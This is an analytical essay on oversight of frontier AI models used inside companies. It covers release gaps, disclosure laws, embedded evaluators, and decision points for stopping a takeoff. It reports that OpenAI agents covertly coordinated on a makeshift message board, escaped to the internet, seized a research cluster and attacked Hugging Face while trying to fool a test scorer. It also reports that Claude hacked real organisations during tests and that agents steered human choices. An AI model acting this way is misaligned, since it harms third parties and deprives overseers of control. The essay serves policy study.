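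At the time of the poll, the public was well behind Anthropic's staff in access to new models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and put a model of the same class on general sale in June, at least ten weeks after the poll. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", so employees were probably using early versions well before it was finished. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in its July incident, so outsiders would have had no release at which to step in.

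Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to fully automate AI research between 2027 and 2028. That is at least four years earlier than METR's forecast of near-complete automation by 2032. The companies have seen models that METR hasn't, but they also have an interest in telling investors that automation is close.

### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic's benchmarks show a faster trend and Epoch AI's, as of August 2026, did not, but the disagreement is only about whether progress sped up again in late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had already found an earlier acceleration, which it dated to April 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years the paper examined as in the two years before. Epoch AI noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem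 at length before answering.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the details behind the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and supports Anthropic's account, with large uncertainties. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Nearly all of that earlier period came after the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI reported, so this would be a second acceleration.

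The result depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

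A real acceleration could also take time to show up in public data. Independent testers mostly test models that outsiders can use, so they may not see an improvement in a company's internal models for months.

Anthropic had more information than it gave the public. The public version of its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

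The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But doubled progress is one of the tests for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy, and readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the company was to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

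METR couldn't fully correct this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but it means the most useful evidence about automated research may also be the hardest to publish.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case of trouble with an internal model is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face. During their hacking tests, the agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below.

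| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff, who didn't know about the message board |
| 8 July | After OpenAI's repairs, agents rebuilt the message board and got back onto the internet | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
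| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI still didn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and published a statement | Everyone |

Hugging Face had already gone to the police (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). In its announcement, the company described the model behind the attack as "still not known" (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

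About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and OpenAI's public statement. For most of that time, OpenAI's leaders couldn't have controlled this decision point, because they lacked information that some of their staff had. If the people handling the outage had known what their colleagues saw in May, they might not have let the tests resume.

The public account also changed several times. OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI (2026), called the main model "pre-release", a description the company corrected a week later. The statement also said the models were looking for the test's answers. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. They found that the 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had asked METR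 and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and most of OpenAI's response.

Outsiders learned of the attack quickly because it had an outside victim. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. If they had attacked only OpenAI, the public would have found out only if the company reported it. The same would be true if a model sabotaged a safety test or its successor's training data.

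OpenAI has since become faster at detecting such behaviour. In a later incident that it disclosed voluntarily, its monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours.

### Handing over work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They use "handoff" for the whole process of delegating AI research to AI agents, and consider it complete when no human is involved any longer. They divide it into the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions about what to do next.

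Companies have handed nearly all of the work over to AI, which makes the remaining human steps look like a bigger source of delay. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, so they would take a fifth as long without the waiting. A company that keeps people involved for safety gives up more speed each time the rest of the process gets faster.

Review is moving the same way. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its monitoring system flags around 100,000 of their transcripts a week, and people examine about 50 of those. Since the system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, people examine about one in every one to two million transcripts overall.

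This may be less serious than it sounds, because the figure counts dedicated safety reviewers but not engineers who check their own agents' work. Reading 50 transcripts could also be enough if the automated monitors choose the right ones, but Anthropic has said it didn't test its human review step extensively. A serious incident could still overwhelm the reviewers. At the normal rate, 5,000 flags would take them 100 weeks, though the company could presumably assign more people.

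The paper's summary claims more about decisions than its evidence supports. It cites the 26 per cent of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads as a sign that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. But people still supervise that work and approve the results, and the paper later says that people make the most important decisions about whether to go ahead.

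AI has made more progress with smaller decisions. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't work as well on full-size models.

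Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. This suggests that Claude is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

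AI can steer people's decisions even when they have the final say. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among those that agents send to managers, and count how many the managers reject. US airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays.

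### Why the gap may stay small

The strongest reason to expect short delays before release is that a model kept inside the company earns nothing directly, and customers may leave for a rival that releases a better one first. Anthropic also needs rapid revenue growth to pay its cloud suppliers.

Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that this could change if using the best models for research became more profitable than selling them. It hasn't happened yet, since frontier companies still compete hard for customers. But serving customers takes only about a fifth of Anthropic's compute spending, so the company could keep a model to itself and still do most of what it does with its chips. Caution can also widen the gap, as when Anthropic's November pause in general releases didn't apply to its own staff.

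Companies also disclose a lot voluntarily. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published the model's benchmark results and a warning about its hacking ability. OpenAI announced in September that about 10,000 of its agents had worked together for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Rivals and governments can learn a good deal about a company's abilities from such announcements.

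Outsiders learn much less about how the company uses its models day to day. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons to keep this private, because details of how they divide their compute could reveal research plans. Public evidence that one company had moved a lot of compute to internal research could also push its competitors to do the same. The researchers suggest that companies publish summaries and give regulators the details in confidence.

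Leaks and staff who change jobs make long-term secrecy difficult. Leaked information revealed that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's previous best. Engineers who move to a competitor remember what worked at their last company, which helps rivals catch up and makes a large hidden lead harder to build.

But information that arrives this way is often incomplete or late. In 2023 a journalist reported an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, it was too late for anyone outside Anthropic to influence how the company had used that model or what it had built next.

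## What disclosure laws and outside evaluators reveal

Outsiders can now learn about internal deployment from required reports and outside evaluations, as well as from leaks and company announcements. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report on their internal use of AI. The European Union has related rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Outside evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators and regulators can see much more than any outsider could a year ago, but regulators mostly receive summaries, and few of the people who see the details can stop anything.

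### Three gaps in the laws

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined these laws as of January 2026 and found three gaps: unclear scope, one-off assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. They trace all three to the rules for ordinary products, which a company finishes, tests and then sells.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines extensive use. It could depend on how many people use the model, for how long, or how much they rely on its work. A company could give a new model to 50 researchers for a month and call it testing. The federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal leaves a larger gap, because its main penalty applies only when a developer makes a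 model available outside the company.

Assessments go out of date because a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to report. If the company reported only improvements of more than 10 per cent, ten successive improvements of 5 per cent would make the model 63 per cent better without a new report.

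Regulators also can't easily ask about systems they don't know exist. Users, journalists and competitors may notice problems with a released model, but they don't see an internal one. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register with the state every two years. California has no register. Registration matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which every regulator already knows about, and a register of companies doesn't show which models each company is using or what those models can do.

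### What companies must report

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on internal use | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | A general safety framework, with a detailed report once a model is on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
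| Frequency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months | After changes that the company considers material |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Independent checks | None | None | The Commission can request documents and evaluate models |

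The two state laws are nearly identical. The summaries are confidential and don't have to include test results or incident logs, so a regulator has to take the company's description on trust. Companies must also publish a safety framework that explains how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a company doesn't follow its own framework. For comparison, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $1 million in rent every 14 minutes once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

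The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is the main way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must reassess a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change, such as access to new tools, has materially undermined their case that it is safe. This rule suits a changing system better than a fixed date for reassessment would, but it still depends on the company's judgement.

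Disclosure can come late despite seemingly strict incident deadlines, because a company can take much longer to recognise an incident than to report it. This happened with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a statement within about two days of connecting its agents to the attack, well inside both California's deadline and New York's. But it had first seen the agents' behaviour in late May. If it had treated that behaviour as a reportable incident, it would have had to notify California by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack.

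The May events probably didn't meet California's definition, which covers loss of control that causes injury or death. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Early warnings often look minor, so a law that covers only serious incidents will miss many of them.

### Does the EU AI Act already cover internal use?

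The AI Act might give European regulators much more information than the state laws do, depending on how courts read it. Pistillo (2026) examines arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and considers the question open.

The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. It would seem to cover a research agent that Anthropic's staff used every day in Dublin. The Act can also apply to a system outside the EU if people use its output in the EU, so it might cover a model in San Francisco that writes code for a European office.

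These provisions concern AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to models, and only once a company has placed them on the market. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper note that a model usually needs tools and access to computers to do real work in a company, so this would cover most internal models in regular use.

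A company must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when it places the model on the market. If internal use counts as placing it on the market, the report is due before the company starts using the model for research. Otherwise, the AI Office may see only the company's general framework until release.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for its research agents. A model that writes the code and training data for the next commercial model seems essential to that product, but a company with a lot to lose would contest this.

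The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper think the first exemption covers systems such as models that scientists deliberately misalign in order to study them, and shouldn't cover using AI to speed up commercial development. The second exemption should end once staff start using the system for their work, though a company could keep describing that work as testing. A company could also try to avoid the Act by keeping the model away from its European offices.

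### What companies could disclose

Even a law that clearly covered internal use would need to specify what belongs in a report. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four areas:

- Capabilities: how internal models score on tests of AI research, and how far they differ from public ones.
- Usage: which tasks they do, and whether they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.
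- Safeguards: how the company monitors them, and whether it has tested whether a model could fool the monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour.

Companies would answer every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. For companies that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four questions. One is what proportion of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and how. The answer would be especially useful during a gradual takeoff, because if the proportion fell from 90 per cent to 10 per cent in a year, a regulator would know that the company was approaching a handoff.

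Companies have reasons to withhold this information besides keeping their research plans private. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help a thief, or a misaligned model, get past it. Poor test results could embarrass a company and attract regulators. A company that expects to publish what it finds might not look as hard for problems. A company could also use a competitor's weaker safeguards as an excuse for not improving its own.

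Security is a good reason to give sensitive details only to regulators and evaluators. Embarrassment is a much worse reason for secrecy, since outsiders most need to know about weak safeguards. Some disclosure is clearly possible, because Anthropic has already revealed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before using it widely inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a record that could later count against them. This seems optimistic, given that Anthropic's public statement in August about the speed of its research was accurate but left out a lot.

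### Whistleblowers

Employees could tell a regulator when a company's report is wrong or incomplete. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. As Kwon and Casper explain, large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on any investigation.

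The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who builds training software and notices something alarming might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal, including letting a model design its successor with little human review.

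The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also covers contractors and former employees, though it would mostly help people who work in Europe. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

Legal protection can't remove all the personal risk of speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the threat to former employees' shares after journalists reported on it, and he kept his. Few people would take that risk. A whistleblower must also recognise the danger, which is hard when different teams hold different parts of the evidence, as they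 did before the Hugging Face attack.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

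For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) let METR study the strongest models they had in-house and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to examine whole companies and to be repeated periodically, whether or not they were about to release a model. Repeating the exercise addresses the problem of one-off assessments, but the companies took part voluntarily and approved which confidential details METR could publish.

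Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

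Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto publication, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Its other evaluators, including staff from SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

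### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, but their terms fall well short of this.

| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control | Two reports, with possible redactions |
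| METR | Staff search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may test its monitoring again | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce | Staff spend six weeks reviewing selected alignment tests and a handful of models, at least one of them internal | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | Researchers study the internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

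Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce isn't taking payment. It can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not any results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. It will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

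Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

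Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. This right is valuable because readers who know that OpenAI refused to confirm something can at least tell where to be suspicious.

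Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI chose excellent evaluators but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Both points seem right. Four groups of capable outsiders will examine things no outsider could see a year ago, but OpenAI has chosen most of what they will examine.

The companies also control whether outside evaluators keep their access. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, and OpenAI doesn't have to renew either. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the terms. Anthropic describes METR's access as ongoing, but it is just as voluntary. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that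 some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

### What METR has found

METR's published work suggests that it is willing to criticise its hosts. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"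 and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also came to think, from examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Models become more capable during a takeoff. If they are safe today mainly because their capabilities are limited, the same safeguards could be inadequate a few generations later.

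Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but redacted nothing. It redacted far more from METR's November report on the speed of the company's research, probably because those details would help competitors more than criticism of its safety case would. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew what kinds of material were missing.

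The prospect of outside scrutiny can also lead a company to examine its own conduct more closely. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records for METR, the company discovered that its search had missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Without METR's involvement, the fourth break-in might have gone unnoticed for much longer than seven months.

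METR found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI reported fixing those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hadn't evaluated the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

Better access won't settle every disagreement about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has an established method for measuring whether a model might try to seize control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with agreed standards, whereas METR has to decide what good evidence would look like. Cotra therefore worries about leaving these judgements to a few people working in private. Other researchers can't improve the methods if they can't see the evidence.

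### From seeing to stopping

Suppose METR's staff at Anthropic find that an internal model has been tampering with its successor's safety tests. They can tell Anthropic's managers the same day. If the managers do nothing, METR can publish a report, subject to redactions, and hope that the board, the government or the public reacts. METR can't order Anthropic to switch off the model or delay the next training run.

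METR might want to warn a regulator privately, but whether it could would depend on its contract with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues note that the terms of such contracts are rarely public. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably wouldn't help, because they cover the developer's employees, not METR's.

Transluce has a better way to raise disputes with OpenAI. It can take disagreements over access or redactions directly to the company's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings and can halt a release, though perhaps not internal use.

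Government agencies vary just as much in their power to act on a report. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a worrying report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't let it stop a company from using a model. The state's attorney general can seek fines if the company has broken the law, but a company that reports an alarming risk accurately and on time may have fully complied. The European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, so a detailed report to its AI Office could lead directly to action.

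When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is useful mainly because of how the two differ. US law gives federal examiners the power to examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. If regulators find a practice that could seriously weaken the bank, they can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to lift the order.

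Bank regulators can give orders, which METR can't, but they usually can't tell the public why they are worried, as METR can, because bank examiners' findings are usually confidential. An AI regulator might need both powers, since publicity helps when officials are reluctant to act and an order helps when a company ignores publicity.

Statutory powers don't guarantee that anyone will use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. At the time, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they did identify.

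## Whether there are fewer real decision points than it seems

The grid of five groups and seven decision points has 35 cells, but it may contain fewer real chances to stop a dangerous takeoff. If each cell gave a group an independent 5 per cent chance of stepping in successfully, at least one group would succeed 83 per cent of the time. That probability would be lower if several cells represented the same chance or some offered none. *Enough about AI timelines* criticises forecasters for almost never measuring the time left in opportunities for intervention.

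### How independence changes the count

Suppose a company is about to let a misaligned model design its successor. The chief executive, the board, a regulator, a cloud supplier and an insurer each have a 20 per cent chance of stopping it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them stops it is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent.

Now suppose that all five rely on the company's own risk report, and that the report has a 20 per cent chance of containing a warning clear enough to act on. Either all five see the warning or none does, so the chance of a stop is now only 20 per cent, and adding a sixth reader of the same report wouldn't raise it.

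Six successive decision points, each with a 10 per cent chance of a stop, give a 47 per cent chance of at least one stop if they are independent. But if they all depend on whether the same chief executive is willing to fall behind a rival, the chance stays near 10 per cent.

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the five actors relied on the same report half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance of a stop would be 44 per cent, about the same as with two or three fully independent actors.

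Nuclear engineers learned to look for shared weaknesses from a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the material sealing some cables. One of the reactors had several emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and the fire disabled them all. Operators had to cool the reactor with pumps meant for other jobs.

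A shared signal can make it more likely that competitors in a race all stop. The calculations above assume that one actor is enough to stop the bad step. If five rival companies must all stop, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that they all do is 0.03 per cent. If they all respond to the same warning, and it has a 20 per cent chance of convincing them, the chance is 20 per cent. A single warning may therefore be the only way to get competitors to slow down together, even though relying on one is a poor way to catch a hidden mistake.

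### Steps that run together

Some of the seven decision points are hard to find in practice. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or versions of the model, and employees can start using a promising one while training continues, as Anthropic's employees did with Mythos. Deciding whether to allow a model's first internal use therefore requires first settling which checkpoint counts as the model.

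annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule that would create a clear date. A company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Nobody could use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days later, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The company could keep training in the meantime.

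The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid it by improving a model in many small steps.

Development is continuous, but it can still have decision points. Laws set speed limits and voting ages even though speed and maturity are also continuous. But somebody has to set the limit beforehand, and no law yet sets one for checkpoints. Such a rule would be even harder to write for human review, which can shrink a little every week as engineers come to trust their agents.

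### Warnings that nobody has to act on

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people shouldn't expect a clear signal that it is time to act. He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

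Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm. He didn't expect experts to provide one either, since they can misjudge their own field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that even in the best case, people who wait for certainty will "not act until it's too late to help much".

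The events of 2026 support him only in part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the reaction was fairly strong for an incident that killed nobody. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes many people becoming far more alarmed as they learned the details. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that the attack was one of the two developments that persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace.

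But the July attack may not have been a strong enough warning. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks avoiding catastrophe could well require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic considers lobbying Washington for this promising only if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the July attack. If that is right, the federal government may not act until an incident has done serious damage, and such an incident may not happen in time.

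The case for waiting is also reasonable. Amodei considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature, because the models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents. He wrote that studying their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can tell exactly when extra time will be most useful, so an early pause could waste it. The post recommends limits that governments can adjust, such as a cap on development that rises at a controlled rate. Adjustable limits reduce the harm from bad timing, but officials would still have to tighten them based on uncertain evidence.

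One way round the problem is to agree on limits in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. More capable models usually have lower perplexity.

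Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. They point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would understate its abilities. They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider system. Even a flawed limit would give companies something public to react to, which Yudkowsky thought was missing.

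### The price of stopping

Rivalry can make every option except continuing look irresponsible, even though the decision point still exists. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an example. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think that a quick route to superintelligence has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if they take it, and 60 per cent if a competitor does. They would then believe that stopping alone makes the world more dangerous.

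OpenAI's leaders may well believe the same thing with the names reversed. Both companies would then continue, even if both thought that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90 per cent. They would face the same comparison at each decision point and probably reach the same answer, so more decision points would help very little until something changed their view of each other.

Stopping also costs more as a project goes on, even for leaders who sensibly ignore the money they have already spent. Suppose a three-month training run costs $3 billion and the finished model will bring in $4 billion. Cancelling on the first day would cost $1 billion in lost profit. After two months the company has only $1 billion left to spend, so cancelling would cost it $3 billion. Shelving the finished model would cost the full $4 billion. Evidence of danger usually gets better during training, but to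 justify stopping, it would have to be four times as persuasive at the end as at the beginning.

Data centres and long cloud contracts create the same problem on a larger scale, because companies commit to them years before anyone can test the resulting models. However, Epoch AI expects investors to fund the largest expansions one at a time, seeing how much each one's products earn before deciding on the next. Each round of funding is another opportunity to slow down, though investors will mostly be considering revenue.

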